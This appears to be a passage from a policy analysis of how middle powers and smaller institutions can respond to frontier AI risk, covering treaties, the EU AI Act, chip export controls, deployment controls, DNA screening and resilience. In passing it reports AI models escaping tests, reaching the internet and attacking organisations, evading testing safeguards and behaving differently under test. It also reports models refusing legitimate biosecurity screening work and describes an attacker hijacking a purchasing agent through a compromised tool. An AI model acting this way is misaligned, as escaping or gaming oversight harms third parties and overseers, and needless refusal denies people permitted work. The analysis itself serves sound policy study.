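Both plans also depend on countries letting foreigners inspect their most valuable technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as a key uncertainty and compares proposals for an international AI agency or monopoly to early plans for controlling atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused.

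### Research and national policy

People outside the United States can also work on prevention without building a coalition or taking part in negotiations. They can do technical governance research, which studies how governments could monitor and restrict AI in practice. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, such as how governments could make sure that computing centres they know about aren't violating a halt, and what an emergency plan for an AI crisis should contain. They want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development on demand, even if the world has not yet decided to use it. The small foundation could pay three researchers in Nairobi or Warsaw to work on one of these questions.

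National policy is the other modest option. A country could be the first to publicly endorse a superintelligence treaty, or it could sign a preliminary agreement with a few others. It could also ban frontier development on its territory while allowing ordinary uses of AI. In a country with no frontier developer, such a ban sacrifices and changes very little today. It would matter if the United States and China agreed to a halt and developers began looking for somewhere else to work.

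There is little evidence that gestures like these change anything. In one AI wargame at a conference, the team playing the European Union spent most of the game issuing policies that the labs largely ignored. Near the end it announced a treaty to halt the race, and the American and Chinese teams both signed, but players in a game give up nothing real by signing. More encouragingly, diplomatic initiatives can outlast the governments that start them. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process when it hosted the G7 in 2023, and the declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris in November 2026 still cites it as groundwork.

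### Leicht's objections and the replies

In early 2026 Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argued that safety advocates should stop trying to influence frontier development from abroad and help their own countries prepare for AI instead. He thinks outside pressure fails and will fail more often. Although he calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice an effective tool, he expects that any developer that finds a rule too annoying will get the US government to help it avoid complying. He also doubts that the EU's transparency rules add much to SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

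Leicht's explanation is that rules for foreign companies work best when few politicians are watching. He suggests that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, succeeded because mid-level officials could settle the details quietly and companies had built their compliance systems around it before serious opposition formed. AI rules already face political scrutiny. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes a warning from the US Embassy that British rules would burden American firms, and an executive order against "overseas extortion" of US technology companies.

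He also objects that coalition members would gain by defecting. Leicht credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about how much force their goal requires, but sees their plan as an all-in strategy with no way to back out. Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive to defect. Suppose membership costs a country 2% of its GDP in lost business with the superpowers. Staying out costs it 5% multiplied by the coalition's share of world GDP, because members trade less with outsiders. When the coalition has 20% of world GDP, staying out costs 1%, so any member would be 1% richer if it left. The two costs are equal only when the coalition's share reaches 40%. So the agreement would take effect while every member still had a reason to leave.

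Acting together spreads the retaliation but doesn't solve this problem, because a superpower can privately offer one wavering member an exemption. Setting the activation point at 40% would solve it in this example, but 40% would be very hard to reach without either superpower. A government that fears extinction might accept the loss of income for the sake of safety, but it would still be tempted to leave and benefit from whatever safety the remaining members achieved.

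Leicht also argues that advocates who ask a government to use its leverage over Washington on the world's behalf look indifferent to the national interest, and then lose influence on questions where they could help. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. Talented staff and money are also scarce, so every campaign for a treaty leaves less of both for work at home.

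This objection has weakened since September 2026, when several heads of government took up the cause themselves. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney about a plan for regulating AI and got a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, then published a two-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), which mentions recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. Evidently these leaders did not expect calling for global AI controls to make them look naive at home. But they asked for testing and oversight, and none of them has proposed embargoes on the United States or a right to strike first. Leicht's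 warning about credibility still seems right for the coalition proposal, but less so for the modest version.

Defenders of treaty work also reply that a crisis could change what governments will accept. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. MIRI's drafters want a treaty text ready if one occurs. This is a reasonable use of a small budget, since a draft costs little and negotiators may need it at short notice. But it relies on a crisis that frightens governments into acting while leaving them in control, and nobody can promise that one will come before irrecoverable harm.

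### The EU AI Act as a test of leverage

The European Union offers the best current test of Leicht's prediction. Its AI Act requires companies that build the most capable models to look for and limit the dangers those models create, and its AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Two incidents from the same summer were the office's first test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

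OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

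So far this is evidence that 27 countries acting together can make a frontier developer answer questions, which none of the four imaginary actors could do alone. There is no public evidence yet that either company has changed how it builds or tests models because of the requests. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year, and a developer that believes it is racing towards superintelligence might choose to pay it.

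The bigger obstacle is legal. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that it covers them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate the models that companies sell but has little power over experiments inside their labs. An AI system could escape human control during such an experiment, before it went on sale.

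Leicht predicted that enforcement would give way once it became burdensome. A fine or an order that survived American pressure would be strong evidence against that prediction, while the Commission dropping the cases after a trade threat would be equally strong evidence for it.

### From the September appeal to the Paris Call

The Finnish and Norwegian appeal is the closest thing to a middle-power coalition on frontier AI. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed its call for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Carney separately proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

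Seven weeks later, France's President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. First reports named six governments, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

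The developers who signed the declaration promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which is useful after the summer's escapes. They also agreed to support independent evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could presumably comply without changing anything. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

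The September appeal asked for mandatory rules, and no frontier developer had to agree to it. Two of the leading developers support the Paris Call, but its commitments are voluntary and heavily qualified. Its government signatories together have roughly 14% of world GDP and 4% of world population, too little to activate the Conjecture and ControlAI agreement.

The UN gives small states another forum. The Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, and UN Secretary-General Guterres has called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, as Xinhua reported. Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can't compel the United States or China, and both can veto binding resolutions in the Security Council.

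Carney favours coalitions formed issue by issue among partners with enough in common, and Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes him approvingly. Shared testing standards and incident alerts suit this approach because a country can join one arrangement and skip another. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) proposes that Britain help organise such cooperation. The Conjecture and ControlAI agreement instead needs a single bloc whose members all escalate together.

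### Control of chip-making equipment

Some middle powers could influence frontier development more directly, through their control over the machines that make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced processors, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of more types of equipment. These controls have already made it harder for Chinese companies to produce advanced AI chips.

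In each case, though, the United States had asked for the restrictions. Nobody has yet used the equipment to constrain American developers, and trying would be much riskier. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against ASML. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Pax Silica, a US-led framework for chip supply that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. Membership probably makes a confrontation even harder. Leicht agrees that countries with strong positions in the supply chain have real leverage, but he thinks using it to halt AI would be economically suicidal. A government might also prefer to save this leverage for securing its own access to AI models.

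An export ban would also take time to work. It would not affect chips already running in data centres or models that people have already downloaded. Refusing to service chipmaking machines already in use would hurt chipmakers sooner, because the machines need regular maintenance, but it would also damage the many industries that depend on the same factories.

Equipment makers would be more useful inside an agreement that the superpowers wanted. MIRI's draft requires someone to track every new AI chip, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could help by controlling who gets chipmaking machines. The middle power of eight million people has no company like ASML, but it could check whether its firms make a lens, chemical or piece of software that chipmakers can't easily replace. This would cost little compared with a diplomatic campaign.

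### An Irish precedent

Ireland had no nuclear weapons in 1958, when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began asking the UN General Assembly to stop them from spreading. He kept submitting revised proposals, and in 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not acquire them. Those two commitments are central to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

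Aiken's persistence helped, and so did Ireland's independence from both military alliances. But the proposal succeeded mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union both came to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. They wrote most of the final treaty, which did much less to restrain them than to restrain other countries. They promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

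If AI follows the same pattern, some kinds of prevention are more likely to succeed than others. The United States and China both have reasons to keep models that can design pathogens away from terrorists, so a small state that drafts rules for this might find both willing to listen. They would probably be less willing to stop racing each other, much as the superpowers of 1968 were unwilling to disarm. An agreement to stop could become possible if both governments came to fear losing control of their own systems, and technical work on verification would then be valuable.

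Any such effort needs the United States and China, the two governments that stayed out of the Paris Call. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs both countries, which are G20 members, on board. *Triple Risk* suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step, and a country without a frontier developer can invite them.

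## The case for controlling how AI is used at home

The case for deployment controls is that an actor that can't choose what frontier developers build can still choose what it connects to the services people depend on, often within months and under laws it already has. A health ministry can keep an AI agent out of its hospitals' drug-ordering systems without a treaty. A grid operator can decide what software may open a circuit breaker, and a court can decide whether judges may draft rulings with a chatbot.

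### Harm through adoption and harm from outside

Some actors suffer harm from AI systems they adopted themselves. In an early version of this problem, Michigan bought a computer system with automated fraud detection for its unemployment office, and between 2013 and 2015 the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The state could have avoided the harm by not buying the system, and could probably have avoided much of it by having a person check each accusation.

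Other harm comes from outsiders who use AI against an actor, regardless of which AI products that actor has bought. A hospital that bans chatbots on its wards will still receive fraudulent emails that criminals wrote with chatbots.

Deployment controls mainly reduce harm that comes through adopting AI. In the earlier example, keeping vendors' AI agents out of patient records lowered the regional hospital's chance of a break-in from 0.4 to 0.3. If the remaining 0.3 comes from intruders who don't need the hospital's own AI, even perfect control over what the hospital installs can remove only a quarter of its risk of a break-in. The share that controls can remove depends on the harm. Dependence on a foreign supplier comes almost entirely through adoption, whereas an engineered virus would spread just as well in a country that used no AI.

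When harm comes through adoption, the details of deployment matter a great deal. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of a model's abilities have limited power to predict risk, because the harm also depends on how people deploy the model and on the society around it. If a hospital uses a model to draft appointment letters, mistakes can embarrass the hospital, but the same model could kill someone if it can change insulin doses.

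Outsiders can also exploit the AI systems an actor has adopted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an AI agent that handles purchasing and has broad access to an organisation's finances, contracts and email. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Even though the attacker was an outsider, the organisation could have limited the damage by giving the agent narrower access.

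### Purchasing conditions and limits on agents

A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to explain how a system works, report later changes and let the buyer switch the system off. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, put such terms into a clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can run its own automated tests on a language model and suspend the model's use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful.

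The right to suspend is valuable because tests before purchase can miss problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish between tests and real use more often than they did a year earlier, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release.

Any buyer can ask for these terms, but suppliers don't have to agree. Even the US government weakened its terms after companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised major objections to a draft clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally. It also caps what a contractor owes for removing a failed system at 25% of the order's value, so the government may have to pay any costs above that.

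Smaller buyers can bargain together. When San José, a Californian city of about a million people, asked companies how their products used data, the companies were reluctant to answer, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Staff found that other public agencies had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023. By August 2025 the GovAI Coalition had more than 850 member agencies, and its members had submitted over 100 contracts that others could buy through. The coalition publishes standard contract clauses and a form on which vendors describe their system's training data, test data and performance (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

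It's less clear that the answers make anyone safer. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied the coalition's form in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) because there was little evidence on how agencies and vendors use such documents. Royall found in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025) that few public authorities had made the available safety tests a condition of purchase. A form costs little, but an agency still needs someone who can tell a good answer from marketing.

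Limits on AI agents depend less on the vendor's honesty. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They also say agents should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. High-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, should wait for human approval, and the people who design or run the system should decide which actions count as high-impact. To make this advice binding on power companies and hospitals, a government would have to write it into law or licences.

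The main drawback of human checks is the staff time they take. Suppose an agent at the hospital takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each. Checking them all would take about 33 hours, or four full-time staff every day. If staff check only the 100 high-impact actions, at three minutes each, the work takes five hours. Hospitals and agencies that can't spare even that will be tempted to drop the checks. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has already called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

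### Fallbacks that staff rehearse

A regulator can also allow AI in an essential service on condition that the operator can run the service without it. The regulator lists the functions that must continue, the operator writes down how staff would perform them, and staff practise on a fixed schedule. This condition controls deployment, because an operator that can't meet it may not switch on the AI, and the fallback it requires adds recovery capacity.

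The closest rule in force is probably the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must test their continuity plans at least once a year and have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical function, which would include an AI model that a bank uses to approve payments. But the law doesn't require a fallback without AI, so a bank could plan to replace one company's model with another's, and both models might fail on the same day if they share a weakness.

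People lose skills they stop practising. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. Still, a hospital that relies on its doctors as the fallback should check that they can do the work without AI.

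A state can require fallbacks for AI systems, and a hospital or firm can adopt them voluntarily. If a hospital turns off its AI triage tool one day in every thirty, it loses about 3% of the time the tool saves, which seems worth it to find out whether triage still works without it.

### The power to suspend a service

Some countries already have Mia Mottley's "kill switch", usually through privacy or financial law. The EU's financial resilience law lets national supervisors, as a last resort, order banks to stop using a critical technology supplier until it deals with a risk. Privacy regulators can stop a company from processing people's data, which effectively shuts down a chatbot.

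Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. The ban did the country little harm, partly because so many people evaded it.

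More recent blocks have followed a similar course. South Korea suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after the company revised its privacy terms. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because users were making sexual images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after xAI promised safeguards. Regulators in larger markets were pressing the company at the same time, so its promise can't be credited to the two blocks alone.

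These cases are decent evidence that a country with no frontier developer can get a company to change a product. But the changes were easy for the companies to make. No country has used a block to make a developer retrain a model or delay its release, and a company would probably fight much harder over that.

Suspension is also harder once a service is essential. A regulator can quickly block a chatbot, but it will hesitate to stop the software that dispenses drugs in every hospital. If the hospitals have rehearsed working without that software, the regulator can suspend it, and the vendor knows this. A government that wants to be able to suspend essential services should therefore require fallbacks first.

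### Checks on DNA orders and large payments

Some controls check a step that an attacker can't easily avoid after using AI, rather than restricting the AI itself. They apply whichever model the attacker used, so they are the main exception to the rule that controls at home do little against outsiders.

For engineered viruses, the step to control is buying DNA. In 2002 scientists built the poliovirus genome from scratch for $300,000. The materials would now cost under $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. AI may help a novice with the design and laboratory work, but somebody still has to make the DNA, and only about 200 companies sell it in gene-length pieces. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches, staff look for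 evidence of a legitimate need, such as earlier publications. Then they ship the order, refuse it or ask for documents.

The United States issued a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026 that takes full effect in October 2027. Laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The policy doesn't cover private buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers receive federal money, so the policy reaches most of them, but an attacker would presumably be among the rest.

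Screening an order for synthetic nucleic acids costs little unless the order is flagged. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite costs per gene-length order of £0.10 for checking the sequence and £0.95 for checking the customer, but £73 for checking the customer behind a flagged order. They also had five AI models and two human experts vet 41 customer profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the experts. Using it cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's time for the final decision.

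Nobody can measure how many attacks screening has prevented, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. In IFP's own model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% has almost no benefit, but the benefits grow quickly above 50–60%, and IFP's target is 80%.

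The effectiveness of screening also depends on whether refusals are reported and whether attackers know which suppliers screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, each catches 90% of dangerous orders, and an attacker picks a supplier at random. The chance of stopping the first order is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If a refusal has no consequences and the attacker tries three suppliers, the chance that all three refuse is 0.72³, or 37%. If the first refusal brings the police, the chance of stopping the attacker stays at 72%. If the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, it falls to zero. So reporting matters as much as coverage, and a public list of suppliers that screen could do harm.

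The middle power of eight million can do little about this by regulating its own suppliers, because it may have only one or two and a virus made elsewhere would cross its border anyway. Rules for buyers reach further because they also influence foreign suppliers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American rules could reach about half of all orders worldwide, although the United States buys only 30–40% of synthetic DNA. The middle power can attach the same condition to its own research grants at little cost. The EU has proposed mandatory screening with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, but Britain's guidance is voluntary and New Zealand's bill has stalled over provisions on genetically modified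 organisms.

The small foundation may have the best opportunity here. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and none who work full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a laboratory.

Payments offer a similar checkpoint. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were AI-generated fakes. A firm can require staff to ring back on a number already on file before any large transfer, which takes a few minutes. States can also require banks to run checks. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before a customer sends a transfer in euros, and warn the customer if they don't match. The check is free for the customer. It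 is too new for anyone to have clearly measured its effect on fraud, and it fails when criminals open an account in a matching name or persuade the victim to ignore the warning.

### Where controls at home stop working

A government can block an AI service, but that doesn't stop people from running an open-weight model on their own computers. In January 2025, Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the company's main model was already free to download. A bank supervisor can still enforce a ban on banks running such a model, because banks keep records and fear fines, but the same approach doesn't work on criminals.

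Small markets, by contrast, risk losing their suppliers. Suppose meeting one country's special rules would cost a supplier $3 million a year, and each user there brings in $2 a year. The supplier needs 1.5 million users in that country to break even. If half of the middle power's eight million people use the product, it has 4 million users and the supplier stays. In a low-income state of ten million where 8% of people use it, it has only 800,000 users, so the supplier would lose money and leave. Even large markets sometimes lose products. In 2024, Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

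If the low-income state copies the wording of the American clause or the EU's rules, the supplier has already paid most of the cost of complying. Even if the state has nobody who can test a model, a right to suspend in its contracts lets it switch the system off when a larger buyer does.

The most serious objection to strict controls is that defenders need AI too. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills in October, by the estimate cited at the start. A hospital that takes six months to approve a new security tool is therefore defending itself with roughly what attackers can download for free. The DNA experiment suggests that a supplier that banned AI would pay about ten times as much to vet a customer. Developers' own safeguards can also keep defenders from using AI. Acelas and colleagues had to leave out several models, including GPT-5, because those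 models often refused the screening work on biosecurity grounds.

This is a good argument against slow, uniform approval, but a weaker one against having controls at all. The hospital could take a week to approve a read-only tool that scans its network for weaknesses, but require a proper trial before approving one that can change prescriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend giving an agent more access and independence in stages, as its operator learns how it behaves.

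### What the regional hospital can do alone

The hospital controls its own wards, accounts and passwords, so it can impose many of these measures next month. It can't do much about its vendors' other customers or people who never deal with the hospital.

| Problem | What the hospital can do alone | What needs a national rule |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent corrupts patient records | Refuse the agent, or let it read records but not change them | Warnings to every hospital when the agent fails at one |
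| A vendor changes the model inside its software | Ask for notice and retest the software regularly | Notice of changes as a condition of selling to any hospital |
| An AI triage tool becomes unsafe | Switch it off and use the rehearsed fallback | An order for all hospitals to stop using it |
| Fraudsters imitate the finance director | Ring back before large payments | Name checks by banks |
| Someone engineers a virus | Buy DNA for its own laboratory only from suppliers that screen | Mandatory screening, in as many countries as possible |

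The hardest part is controlling vendors. A vendor may add an AI feature to its records software in a routine update, and the hospital may not find out until a nurse asks about it. The contract can forbid this, but a vendor with hundreds of customers might not change its terms for one hospital. The hospital could ask its neighbours whether they have the same complaint, as San José did.

National rules also make it easier to keep controls that cost money. A hospital that pays staff to approve an agent's drug orders spends more than a neighbour that lets the agent order freely, so it will face repeated pressure to drop the approval step. DNA suppliers face the same pressure. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that suppliers that screen risk losing customers to rivals that deliver faster and ask fewer questions. If the regulator requires human approval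 at both hospitals, neither can save money by dropping it.

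## The case for building capacity to withstand and recover

A town council can't choose which AI model a criminal uses to write fraudulent emails to its staff. With cases like this in mind, some people argue that actors with little influence over AI development should put most of their effort into absorbing harm, a goal they usually call resilience. They expect some harm to get past every treaty and purchasing rule, and they think the council can do more about the damage than about its causes. Their reasons differ, and some depend on forecasts about AI that may be wrong.

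### Why control may weaken as AI spreads

Bernardi and colleagues expect it to become harder to control who develops and obtains AI, because training keeps getting cheaper. In 2020, the computing used to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3's training took. A law covering every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to more developers each year, and might one day apply to private individuals. A law covering only the most advanced models is easier to enforce, but once a dangerous ability is common, many models that have it are no longer covered.

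Safeguards inside models are also unreliable. Some developers release models without them, and a small team that has a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's Llama model a week after Meta offered it to researchers. Restrictions also block good uses. A model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a medical student. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues that societies have only a short time to prepare while the threats are still fairly limited.

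This argument fits misuse better than loss of control. Criminals can wait for a capability to become cheap, whereas the first AI system that people can't stop would probably appear at the frontier, where there are still few developers to regulate. Bernardi and colleagues also propose adaptation as a complement to controlling capabilities, and they don't say what share of the effort it should get. To argue that actors with little influence should put most of their effort into adaptation, one must also show that they are especially bad at controlling capabilities and reasonably good at protecting themselves.

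### Resilience when experts disagree

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call resilience "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". They want governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models.

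Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. There is no set of similar past events to count, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They call three groups of measures "no regret":

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
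- building the expertise, transparency and international cooperation that good policy needs
- setting up early warning, incident reporting and defences against known risks

A fourth group of measures includes releasing open models and having several regulators compete. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would help if AI remains a tool that people control, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They would pursue such measures cautiously for now.

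They also think nonproliferation makes societies brittle. If only a few companies have powerful models, thousands of products depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for a similar reason. A government that relies on keeping a model secret may have few other defenses when someone steals it.

The essay assumes that AI will change society over decades, and it predicts that hospitals, power companies and other safety-critical users will adopt AI slowly. That prediction looks weaker now. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, countries have less time to build defences. The three "no regret" groups still make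 sense, because they don't depend on slow change, and a middle power can adopt them without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Rejecting nonproliferation, as the essay does, is much riskier, because it could be disastrous if the forecast is wrong.

### Resilience in the national interest

Leicht, who doubts that outsiders can influence frontier developers, argues for resilience. He expects AI misuse to hurt middle powers early because their governments pay less attention to AI and may be late to adopt defences, while their citizens are rich enough to attract fraud and blackmail. A frightened American government might respond by regulating the models, but Leicht thinks European governments can't do that, so they would have to fund defences. He considers work on how AI is deployed in middle powers "tractable and neglected".

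He also sees a political opening because European and some East Asian countries are rearming, and their defence budgets could pay for technology that protects against AI misuse. Advocates would have to present the spending as protection against AI that the country can't control, since no government wants to pay so that American labs can move faster.

Leicht worries about the economy as well as attacks. If AI takes jobs in the United States, the government can tax the companies that profit and support the people who lost work. When a middle power's workers lose their jobs to AI, their former wages go to American labs, and the middle power has no such companies to tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. That could make them richer and better able to bear a shock,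 but it would also connect more of their services to AI.

Leicht infers from the incentives of governments and criminals, without data on actual attacks, that middle powers will suffer early. American households are also rich targets, so it is uncertain who will be hit first. His argument for defence doesn't depend on the order, because a country that is hit second still needs defences.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, treats resilience as a way for countries and firms to compete. The paper builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, some accidents are inevitable because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many such accidents. A country would then gain from AI only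 what remains after it has paid for the damage. Countries that never tried to build advanced AI would have no development costs to recover and could learn from early adopters' mistakes.

In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late overtakes the leader because its damage costs are 5% lower. How long this takes depends on how large the damage is relative to the benefits. As an invented example, suppose AI brings the leader 100 a year in benefits and 95 in damage, a net gain of 5. A follower starts three years later with the same benefits and 5% less damage, for a net gain of 9.75 a year. The leader is 15 ahead when the follower starts, and the follower catches up in just over three years. If the leader's damage were only 10 a year, the leader would be 270 ahead when the follower starts. The follower would close the gap by 0.5 a year and take 540 years to catch up.

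Resilience gives a country a large competitive advantage only if AI does almost as much harm as good, or more harm than good. Jackson agrees that resilience matters less in the more favourable scenarios. A government that expects AI to be mostly beneficial would gain more by adopting it sooner, and would need some other reason to put resilience first.

### A town council and the adaptation cycle

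Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting. A society adapts by repeatedly assessing the risks, choosing responses, then putting them in place and measuring whether they work.

Suppose criminals use AI to imitate a real building contractor's writing and ask a town council's finance office to send the next payment to a new bank account. To assess the risk, the council collects the suspicious emails staff report, asks neighbouring councils what they have received, and checks which payments a single employee can redirect.

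The council can then choose responses of all three kinds. To avoid some attacks, it takes the names and direct addresses of payment staff off its website. It can't hide as much as a private company can, because many councils must publish their larger contracts, which criminals can read. The threat of punishment may do little to deter criminals who live abroad.

The council defends itself against the emails that still arrive by labelling messages from outside, requiring a second login step and having two people approve any change of bank details. It prepares to remedy a successful theft by planning how to ask its bank to recall a payment and by keeping an emergency fund so it can still pay the contractor.

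Suppose the criminals send 200 emails a year, one in 100 succeeds, and each success costs $100,000. The council's expected loss is $200,000 a year. If avoidance halves the number of emails, defence cuts the success rate to one in 500, and remedies cut the cost of a success to $40,000, the expected loss falls to 100 × 0.002 × $40,000 = $8,000. Defence alone, the most effective of the three measures, would reduce it only to $40,000.

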